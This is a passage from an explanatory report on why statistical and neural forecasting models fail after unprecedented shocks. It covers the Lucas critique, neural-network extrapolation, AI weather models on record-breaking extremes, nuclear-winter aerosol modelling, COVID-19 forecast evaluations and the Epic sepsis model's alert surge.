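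Time-varying parameters help more after a break than before it. A common version assumes that each month's constant equals the previous month's plus a small random change. The best forecast of next month's constant is then the current estimate, so the model gives no warning of a break. How fast the estimate adjusts afterwards depends on how much change the modeller allowed for. If the port model corrected its constant by a tenth of each month's error, the average error would take ten months to fall from 20 to about 7. Correcting by half would bring it below 1 after five months. But the model would then treat half of every random disturbance as a lasting change, which would make its typical error in stable conditions about 15% larger.

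A modeller could also build breaks into the distribution itself, for example by giving the port a 1% chance each month of a permanent fall to 60. The law of iterated expectations would hold again for this larger distribution. The defenders are therefore right that a forward-looking model need not ignore breaks, but the modeller has to list the possible breaks in advance, with their probabilities and effects. That is feasible for recessions, which recur, but the historical record gives little basis for estimating the probability or effects of a nuclear detonation.

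### When people change their behaviour

Hendry found that most of the sudden shifts in British economic growth since the Second World War coincided with major changes in economic policy. Policy changes create a special problem for forecasters because people respond by changing the behaviour that the model was fitted to. The American economist Robert Lucas described this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists now call his argument the Lucas critique.

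Lucas wrote the standard forecasting model of the time as:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

y is the state of the economy, x includes outside influences such as taxes and government spending, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To predict the effects of a new policy, economists changed x and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect policy to be, so a new policy can change θ too.

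One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Earlier estimates treated every change in the credit as permanent, but a credit that will soon expire gives companies a much stronger reason to buy this year instead of next. Lucas considered a credit that typically lasts one year and returns after about five. In a simplified model where capital costs 14% a year and equipment loses 15% of its value a year, switching on that credit had about 4.5 times the effect of switching on a permanent one. Lucas expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust. Even so, an equation estimated under one kind of credit would badly mispredict the effect of the other.

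The best-known case is the Phillips curve, an apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's version, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes part of the general rise for stronger demand for its own product. Suppose output exceeds its normal level by half the difference between actual and expected inflation. While people expect 2% inflation, an equation fitted to the data will link 6% inflation to output 2% above normal. A government might then aim for 6% permanently. Once people expect 6%, the gain disappears, but the old equation still forecasts it. As in the port problem, the equation treats something as constant that can change, in this case the inflation people expect.

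A relationship in the data can break down without a new government policy. For example, a fuel model may be fitted to data in which drivers buy less petrol when the price rises. After a nuclear detonation, drivers who expect the pumps to run dry might fill their tanks even as the price rises, which would reverse the relationship.

Lucas accepted that the large economic models of the time forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors, which helped them follow slow changes in the parameters θ. This short-term accuracy was not evidence that the models could predict the effects of an untried policy.

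Many economists responded by modelling people's goals and expectations directly, hoping that these would stay the same when policy changed. Two Federal Reserve economists, Estrella and Fuhrer, tested this in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (1999). They fitted an equation for American interest rates to data up to autumn 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed its methods. The equation's typical error rose from 0.77 before the change to 1.85 after it, a clear sign that policy had shifted. Equations for inflation and output that used only past values fitted the data far better than equations that included expectations of the future, and some of the forward-looking models were less stable across policy changes.

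The Lucas critique identifies a real way for forecasts to fail, but the size of the error has to be measured in each case, because people may not notice a policy change or form expectations as the theory assumes. Estrella and Fuhrer also warn that a model that stayed stable through past changes may not remain stable through future ones. They could only study changes in how interest rates were set, which are minor compared with the loss of a city.

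### What neural networks predict far from their data

Neural networks can learn much more complicated rules than the port equation, but the way they learn also ties their forecasts to past averages. Developers often train numerical forecasting networks to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of the outcomes that followed similar inputs. Suppose that, out of 100 months with similar inputs, 99 were followed by cargo of 100 and one by a collapse to 20. The best forecast is 99.2, which barely reflects the collapse. If a war later raises the chance of collapse to 50%, the correct average falls to 60, but a network whose inputs look the same will still predict 99.2. Training on absolute error instead would produce the median, 100, which doesn't reflect the collapse at all.

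A neural network's predictions outside its training range depend largely on how the network is built. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the predictions of a simplified network with two layers and unlimited width approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. They also trained ordinary networks of various sizes and found that straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in those networks' predictions outside the training range.

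In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce x² for values of x between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 near x = 3, so a ReLU network continues along roughly 6x − 9 beyond that point. At x = 6 that line gives 27, while the correct answer is 36. Smoother units do not solve the problem. A network using GELU, which is common in modern language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000.

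Extrapolating in a straight line works if the true relationship is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their simplified network learns a linear relationship correctly everywhere, given enough training data spread in all directions from the origin. Their ordinary networks extrapolated badly when one of the inputs had the same value throughout training. Forecasters have the same problem before an unprecedented shock. If a port model is trained only on years when the neighbouring ports were open, its data contain no information about the effect of closing them.

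In other networks, predictions instead tend to drift towards a constant as inputs differ more from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which tested image and text models on eight datasets. The constant was close to the best single answer a model could give without using the input, which for squared error is the training average. The researchers traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the output depended mostly on the network's built-in constants.

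At the port, a network that behaves this way would return to the training average of 100 just when the average has changed. The old equation did the same, but for a different reason.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, help explain why some networks' predictions keep following a straight line while others level out. Layer normalisation, a common step, rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard average and spread. They proved that in networks of unlimited width, a single such step keeps the average prediction within a finite bound, however extreme the input. Without it, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. The results for small networks were consistent with the theory, as predictions continued the local trend without normalisation while those with it soon flattened.

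A bounded forecast can still be wrong, and this bound may be very loose. Rocha and colleagues conclude that runaway predictions are mainly a danger for unnormalised networks that forecast numbers from a few inputs, while the predictions of normalised networks with many inputs tend to settle near a constant. They consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because the error is harder to notice. A port forecast of 3 million containers would alert everyone, but a forecast of 100,000 looks reasonable.

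These results carry over only partly to forecasting. Kang and colleagues did not test time series, and they assumed that the relationship between input and outcome stayed the same, which may well be untrue after a regime change. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network. Many time-series networks subtract the average of the recent data before forecasting and add it back afterwards, so their forecasts can follow a location shift as new months replace old ones, although the first forecasts after the break will still be wrong.

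The constant can even be useful if designers choose it well. Kang and colleagues trained an image classifier to predict its reward for each answer, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten categories, each label was worth −3.5 points on average. As the images became noisier, the network's predictions drifted towards these averages, so it declined more often. An ordinary cargo forecast has no option to decline unless someone builds one in.

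### The limits of a guarantee

Learning theory does offer a limit on how badly a model can do in new conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a hospital will run out of beds tomorrow. They call the training conditions the source, S, and the new conditions the target, T. Leaving out a term for sampling error, a prediction rule h satisfies:

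ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

In words, the error rate in the new conditions is at most the sum of three things:

- ε_S(h) is the rule's error rate in the old conditions.
- ½ d(S, T) measures how far the inputs have changed. Any two rules the model could have learned will disagree on some share of cases, and this term is the largest change in that share between the old conditions and the new.
- λ is the lowest combined error that any single rule of the same type could achieve across both sets of conditions.

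If these are 5%, 10% and 4%, the rule will be wrong at most 19% of the time after the change.

This helps when the new conditions already exist. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of adapting a spam filter to a new user. The user's unsorted emails are enough to estimate d, by training a second classifier to tell them apart from the emails the filter was trained on. If people broadly agree on what counts as spam, λ should be small.

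Before an unprecedented shock, nobody has inputs from the new conditions, so nobody can estimate d. Inputs may start to arrive after the shock, but λ also depends on outcomes, which take longer to collect. Suppose the hospital's inputs look the same as before, but every answer has reversed, so that the signs that used to precede a quiet day now precede a full ward. Then d is zero, but λ is 100%, because any rule that is right in one set of conditions is wrong in the other. If the rule had a 5% error rate in the old conditions, the guarantee is only that its error rate in the new ones will be at most 105%, which is uninformative. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that when λ is large, training on the old conditions alone can't be expected to produce a good rule.

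### When the cause is not an input

A model cannot respond to an event that does not affect its inputs. For example, a network that forecasts electricity demand from the hour, the temperature and the past week's demand will make the same forecast whenever those inputs are the same, even if a nuclear weapon has just exploded in a city 300 kilometres away.

More or better training on the same inputs would not change this. Let X be the inputs and z the missing cause. The best forecast from X alone is an average over the possible causes, weighted by their probabilities:

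E[Y | X] = Σ P(z | X) × E[Y | X, z]

If the training data contain no detonations, the network's estimate of this average is just the forecast for an ordinary morning.

The forecast changes only when the shock affects its inputs, for example when demand falls because factories have closed. Even then, the network responds as it would to a similar fall in the training data, such as one on a public holiday, after which demand soon returned to normal.

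A model can't learn the effect of a cause that never occurs in its training data, even if the designers add an input for it. Suppose they add a variable that is 1 after a nuclear detonation and 0 otherwise. It is 0 throughout the training data. A network adjusts the weight on each input in proportion to that input's value, so this weight stays at its random starting point, or ends up near zero if the training method also shrinks unused weights. When an operator sets the variable to 1, the forecast will change by an arbitrary amount or hardly at all. The designers would have to get the size of the effect from another source, such as a physical simulation or an expert's estimate.

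## Can AI weather models forecast events they have never seen?

AI weather models can forecast some events that have never happened before in a region, as long as their training data include similar events from elsewhere. There is little evidence that they can forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data, and they cannot predict the effects of a cause that is missing from their inputs.

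Weather is the cleanest test of forecasting beyond the training data, because the physics is known and does not change. A record heatwave brings new inputs, but the same physical laws apply, whereas in an economic crisis the relationships between variables usually change too. Weather data are also plentiful. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF also runs a physics-based forecasting system, which is a strong benchmark for the AI models because its equations still hold when temperatures exceed the local record.

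### Heat, cold and wind records

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, the first global comparison of AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the period most of the AI models were trained on. Anything beyond those limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. A cell in Siberia could therefore set a February heat record at a temperature that would be normal in May.

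In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The comparison used two readings a day from every cell, so even the heat records were only about one reading in 1,100. A model could do badly on all of them with little effect on its average score. The records are also not all independent, because one heatwave can set them in many neighbouring cells.

Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, along with operational versions of the first two, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020, the AI models beat HRES on wind at nearly every lead time, and all except Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost every lead time. The gap was widest for short-range forecasts and narrowed beyond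 five days. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

The AI models' forecasts were also too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme local value in the training data. HRES's errors grew much less with the margin, and for cold records they hardly grew at all. The AI models predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones, so consulting several of them would offer less protection than it seems to.

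### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when something extreme happened can reward forecasters who predict extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts a flood every day would get a perfect score if only flood days counted, because every false alarm would fall on a day that was left out.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this by repeating the comparison on cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, although there were far fewer cases. For any given share of records caught, HRES also raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast. A benchmark can also reduce the problem by including less extreme days. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) adds marginal events to its severe heatwaves, freezes and storm days,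 so a model that always forecasts a disaster loses points.

Choosing cases by their outcome can also make an unbiased forecast look biased, an objection that *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) raises against the study. Suppose the possible temperatures three days from now follow a bell curve with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. Over all such days, the errors of a 38°C forecast average zero. But the days that turn out hotter than 40°C average about 41°C, so on those days the forecast is about 3°C too low on average. On the days hotter than 42°C, it is almost 5°C too low on average.

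A perfect forecast of the average would therefore show the same growing error that Zhang and colleagues found. The AI models they tested were trained on squared error, which teaches a network to predict that average, so the growing error is weak evidence that these models can't extrapolate.

Selection alone cannot explain why HRES came closer, because a single run drawn at random from the same bell curve would also average 38°C on the selected days. Some of the difference may come from the data used as the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed standard practice and scored most of the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 forecasts and found that changing only this reference could reverse the ranking of models. But HRES also won when Zhang and colleagues compared it with the operational AI models on a common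 reference.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Every AI model in that comparison gives a single value for each place and time. Zhang and colleagues did not test newer probabilistic models, such as GenCast and WeatherNext 2, which produce an ensemble, or set of possible outcomes. They expected these models to struggle with record-breaking events too, because the models learn from the same historical data. Two studies in October 2026 found that the probabilistic models did better than the physics-based ensemble, at least for heat.

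*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, a version of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than ECMWF's and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. For example, three and a half days before London's record heat on 19 July 2022, every member of ECMWF's ensemble was too cool.

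A statistical adjustment that weather services often apply to raw forecasts partly fixed ECMWF's problem. It cut the share of records more extreme than every ensemble member to 9–16%. But the adjusted forecasts predicted too many records, and their Brier score for records was still worse than either AI model's.

Wessel and colleagues defined records against 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so its training data may already have included values as extreme as some of those records. Van Velthoven and colleagues removed this advantage by defining records against 1979–2021. They tested four AI ensembles on 2022, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast. For heat and cold, the AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble at almost every lead time and record margin. Their advantage on heat grew with the margin, partly because ECMWF's ensemble forecast too many large-margin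 heat records. For wind, their advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

The two studies disagree about how ECMWF's ensemble erred. Wessel and colleagues found that heat records occurred 48% more often than the ensemble's probabilities implied, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it overstated the chance of the most extreme ones. The studies used different definitions, lead times and reference data. Both comparisons also cover a single year, so neither provides much evidence about the rarest heat.

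Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts in 2026 are further evidence that AI models can predict dangerous weather. The meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through September 6, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as good. But the historical record contains many strong hurricanes, so these results don't show how well the model would forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

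### Removing the strongest storms

One way to test a model on storms beyond its experience is to remove the strongest ones from its training data. Sun and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of tropical cyclones, using an AI weather model called FourCastNet. They trained it on five versions of the record from 1979 to 2015:

- The full version contained everything.
- Another left out every sample with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. This removed a quarter of the data.
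- A control version left out a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones, to check whether having less data was itself a problem.
- The last two left out strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific.

For each version they trained five networks from different random starting points, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023. The networks trained on the full and control versions forecast this intensification fairly well, though about a day late. Almost all of their forecasts reached a central pressure below 970 hectopascals, the level that marks a Category 5 storm in ERA5. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

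The results were worse when the forecast began after a storm had already become stronger than any in the restricted data. The networks forecast that it would weaken towards the range they had trained on. An emergency manager would have had no warning that the forecast was unreliable, because these networks matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks.

The restricted networks' training data still included plenty of storms outside the tropics with central pressures just as low. Those storms did not help, probably because they draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses.

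Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong cyclones from only one basin still forecast that storms there would intensify, often to Category 5, although less accurately than the fully trained networks. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the fully trained ones.

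### Dubai's rain and other regions' storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found this kind of transfer in a real event (*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, 2025). In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, killing five people and causing about $3 billion in insured losses. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square centred on the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead.

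A model could do this in two ways. It could extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai to a stronger one, or it could apply what it has learned from equally strong or stronger storms in other places, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. The training data contained many such storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

To test whether GraphCast was extrapolating from Dubai's own storms or drawing on similar storms elsewhere, the researchers trained it further on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in similar storms outside the Dubai area and left Dubai's own history unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm dropped to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns well. The cap should have made little difference if GraphCast had been extrapolating from local storms.

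This is good evidence that the original forecast depended on storms elsewhere. But capping the rain both removes examples of heavy rain and teaches the network that these storms never produce more than 30 mm, which could also suppress extrapolation. Deleting the storms and training from scratch would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues judged that this would take too much compute for GraphCast.

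Transfer did not make GraphCast reliable at forecasting the heaviest rain worldwide. Its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm for the five strongest comparable storms of 2020–23, which produced roughly 90–100 mm in 12 hours. Its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, so even events within the training range can be hard to forecast.

Sun and colleagues trace part of the problem to smoothing. If a model puts a patch of heavy rain slightly in the wrong place, squared error penalises it both for the rain it missed and for the rain it wrongly forecast, so a blurred forecast scores better. FuXi's five-day forecast for Dubai, for example, peaked at only about 25 mm, while its much less blurred one-day forecast reached 44 mm, a difference that the event's rarity alone would not explain.

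In October 2026 the University of Chicago publicised the work on transfer in the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events by Learning from Other Regions*. The final phrase of the title is an important condition. A November review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), cautions that an event that sets a local record may have precedents in a global model's training data. This also limits what the record-breaking tests can show, since a temperature that sets a record in London may be ordinary in Seville. No region has regular nuclear detonations from which a model could learn in this way.

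Another result from October 2026 is more encouraging about extrapolation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that generates whole rainstorms. Its developers trained it without the 96 storms that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen generated 32 versions of each missing storm from its initial rainfall, and many fell in the range of duration and intensity that the training data lacked.

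Generating extreme storms with StormGen is useful for planning scenarios, but it is easier than forecasting them. The developers set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to work out that one is coming. The storms withheld from training were also extreme in their combination of features, so StormGen may have combined the duration of one training storm with the intensity of another.

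### Adding physics and simulated extremes

When the historical record lacks extremes, physics-based models can fill some of the gap. Some hybrid systems use an AI model for the large-scale weather and a physics-based model for the local detail. In one case in the November review, researchers ran a regional physics-based model twice for the July 2023 floods in North China, taking the surrounding weather first from the main American global model and then from Pangu-Weather. Switching to Pangu-Weather extended useful forecasts of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall from 3 days ahead to 8.5. Other hybrids use a neural network to correct a physics-based forecast, and one of these improved ECMWF's rainfall forecasts over East China at all intensities. These results are regional and do not establish that hybrids work for every kind of extreme.

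AI weather models that contain no physical equations still depend on physics-based models, which help produce the historical data they are trained on and, usually, the starting conditions for each forecast (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*). If weather services let their physics-based models deteriorate, their AI forecasts would get worse too.

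Physics-based models can also simulate extremes that have never happened, but waiting for one to appear by chance takes a lot of computing. Estimating the probability of a once-in-1,000-year heatwave directly would take at least 10,000 simulated years. Rare-event sampling reduces the computing needed by concentrating on the simulations heading towards an extreme. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) applied it to week-long heatwaves in France and the American Midwest, using a simplified climate model called PlaSim.

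The 400 PlaSim simulations started on July 2. At set times, an AI model forecast how hot each one would probably get by the beginning of August. The algorithm copied the simulations with the hottest forecasts and ended some of the others. To keep the final probabilities correct, it gave the copies less weight. If it split one simulation into four, for example, each would count a quarter as much.

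The 400 guided simulations matched a reference set of 50,000 ordinary ones, even for heatwaves expected once in tens of thousands of years. With 400 ordinary simulations, the estimates were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For a once-in-10,000-year heatwave, the method produced examples with less than a hundredth of the usual computation, although the gain in the precision of the probability estimate was smaller for France. When Lancelin and colleagues ran the AI model 50,000 times without PlaSim, it got the frequency wrong even for heatwaves expected about once a decade. The method uses the AI model's forecasts only to rank the simulations, and they were accurate enough for that.

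These probabilities describe PlaSim's climate, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely its extremes match the real world's. Still, the approach produces physically consistent examples that developers could add to an AI model's training data. The Chicago group and its collaborators announced that as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of such events (GlobeNewswire, 2026). The announcement gives no figure for the improvement, so the claim is harder to assess than the cyclone experiment. The claim is plausible, though, because in that experiment a model trained with strong cyclones forecast them far better than one trained without them.

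### When the cause is missing

Simulated extremes help only if the physics-based model includes their causes. A hurricane grows out of winds, temperature and humidity, which weather models include. A large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could instead cool the surface by adding fine particles, called aerosols, to the upper atmosphere.

A model with no aerosol input would still have some use if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Suppose the soot cools the surface by 0.5°C a day, and forecasters restart the model every morning from new observations. The starting conditions include the cooling so far, so the next day's forecast is only 0.5°C too warm. But the model still treats the sunlight as normal, so its ten-day forecast is 5°C too warm. The error could be even larger if the model forecast a return to normal temperatures, much as FourCastNet weakened storms that were outside its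 training range. Wind forecasts for the next day or two might remain useful, for example for predicting where smoke will drift, but a forecast of the next growing season would not.

Physics-based models and neural networks both need someone to specify how much aerosol there is and at what height. A physics-based model can then use known equations to calculate the effect on sunlight, but a neural network must also have trained on examples of what such aerosols do.

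*ClimART* (Rühling Cachay, Ramesh and colleagues, 2021) includes a test of this. It is a dataset for neural networks that replace one part of a climate model, the calculation of how sunlight and heat travel through the air. Its more than 10 million examples come from the Canadian Earth System Model, and each describes a column of atmosphere. The researchers set aside the 344,064 examples from 1991, when Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines, to test how networks handle sudden change. They left 1992 and 1993 out of the dataset because aerosols from the eruption were still in the atmosphere, so networks trained on those years could have learned from similar conditions before the test.

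The dataset has one version with aerosols, which has 45 input values for each layer of air, and one without, which has 14. Rühling Cachay and colleagues ran their own experiments on the aerosol-free version, where the volcanic haze affects neither the inputs nor the correct answers, so their results don't measure how well a network would have handled Pinatubo. The experiments also tested another change in the atmosphere, the higher greenhouse-gas levels projected for 2097–99. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors in watts per square metre, a scale on which the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere averages about 340.

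| Type of network | Error in 2007–14 | Error in 2097–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network (multilayer perceptron) | 0.70 | Over 100 |
| Graph network | 0.65 | About 30 |
| Convolutional network | 0.30 | Just under 18 |

The basic and graph networks were almost equally accurate on recent years, but the basic network's error was more than three times as large in the future climate. Nobody could have predicted this from their recent accuracy alone. All three networks had trained on only three years of data (1990, 1999 and 2003), and greenhouse-gas levels varied little across those years compared with the change to come. More varied training data might have reduced the errors considerably.

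Nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for months or years, is a harder problem. Even a network that passed the Pinatubo test might fail, because volcanic aerosols mostly reflect sunlight, while soot absorbs it and heats the surrounding air. ClimART's inputs include black carbon, the main component of soot, but its training years contain far less of it than a nuclear war could produce.

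To fill that gap, developers could train a network on physics-based simulations of many different soot injections. Beucler and colleagues argue that an AI climate model needs a separate input for each outside influence, and that developers should be able to vary these inputs independently during training. History happened only once, with greenhouse gases and aerosols changing together, so a network trained on the historical record may attribute the effect of one to the other.

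A good match to the past is also weak evidence that a model will respond correctly to something new. Beucler and colleagues describe a comparison in which several AI models, given the observed sea temperatures, reproduced major features of the atmosphere between 1979 and 2024. When the organisers raised sea temperatures by the same amount everywhere, the models' responses diverged.

A network trained on nuclear-winter simulations could simulate thousands of scenarios quickly, varying the season, the location of the fires and the amount of smoke. Researchers could check it against simulations withheld from training. But that would show only that the network reproduces the physics-based model, whose response to so much soot also hasn't been tested in the real world. If that model were wrong about how high the smoke rises or how long it stays there, the network would learn the same mistake.

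## How did numerical forecasting models perform in past shocks?

In past shocks, numerical models of human activity were often least reliable when conditions were changing fastest, even if their average scores were good. Unlike the weather, people react to a shock and sometimes to the forecasts, so the relationships a model has learned can change along with its inputs.

A model's forecasts can be accurate on average and still miss the onset of a shock or misjudge its size or the recovery. Suppose weekly deaths from a disease are 100, 100, 200, 400, 400, 200, 100 and 100. The table compares a rule that forecasts the same number of deaths as last week with one that forecasts the same change as last week.

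| Week | Deaths | "No change" forecast | Miss | "Same change again" forecast | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 100 too low | 100 | 100 too low |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 200 too low | 300 | 100 too low |
| 5 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 600 | 200 too high |
| 6 | 200 | 400 | 200 too high | 400 | 200 too high |
| 7 | 100 | 200 | 100 too high | 0 | 100 too low |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 too low |

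Both rules' errors average zero because the low forecasts cancel the high ones, but both rules miss the onset in week 3. The trend-following rule gets closer to the size of the wave in week 4, then overshoots the peak by half and ends up forecasting no deaths.

### COVID-19 deaths and cases

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and individuals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of reported deaths one to four weeks ahead, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The virus had spread across the country before this period began, so the evaluation covers the later waves but not the initial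 shock.

The baseline was a "no change" forecast with a range based on past weekly changes. Eighteen of the 28 models beat it. The Hub's ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts each week, was the most accurate, with 39% less error than the baseline. It produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Its 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, compared with 31–34% for the three most overconfident models.

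Cramer and colleagues also looked at states where deaths were changing quickly. The models generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. In the waves they examined in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95% of outcomes but were very wide.

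Forecasts of cases did worse than forecasts of deaths. Cases rise before deaths, so a good case forecast would give hospitals more notice. Models of deaths could use case counts as an early signal, but models of cases had no equally clear signal. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. Only seven teams' models beat the "no change" baseline at state level. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical scale. As cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals fell below 50%.

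The forecaster's dilemma could again explain some of this, since the outcomes determined which weeks counted as growth, but it can't fully explain such poor coverage. A well-calibrated 95% interval misses 5% of outcomes overall. If a quarter of all weeks were growth weeks and every miss fell in one of them, the interval would still contain 80% of the outcomes in those weeks.

Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Forecasts of an increase were most common for peak weeks, when the increase was ending. In the rising and falling phases, most teams did worse than the baseline, which always predicted a flat line, because the baseline's prediction intervals were wider. Only 3 of the 26 models assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

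The CDC stopped publishing COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. For the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places, at every forecast length.

One team, LNQ-ens1, had nearly correct coverage in every phase. It combined three machine-learning models and reweighted them by hand each week based on their performance the week before. But it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record leaves out two of the hardest periods. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the weighting, the data or one of the three models explained its success.

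### The sepsis alarm

A model can also fail in a shock by raising too many alarms. The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a widely used hospital records system, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off because nurses said they were getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues described the episode in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 as a case of dataset shift, in which a model gets worse because the patients it is used on no longer resemble those in its training data.

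*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar surge elsewhere. It compares the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients fell 35%.

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to about 14%. But it could not have raised the total number of alerts, so the extra alerts must have come from the patients who were there, many of them seriously ill with COVID-19.

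Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so the surge does not prove that the model became less accurate. COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mostly around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have led to the wrong treatment. Staff also had less time to check each alert.

Later evidence suggests this version performed poorly even without a pandemic. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers about 146,000 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The alerts caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

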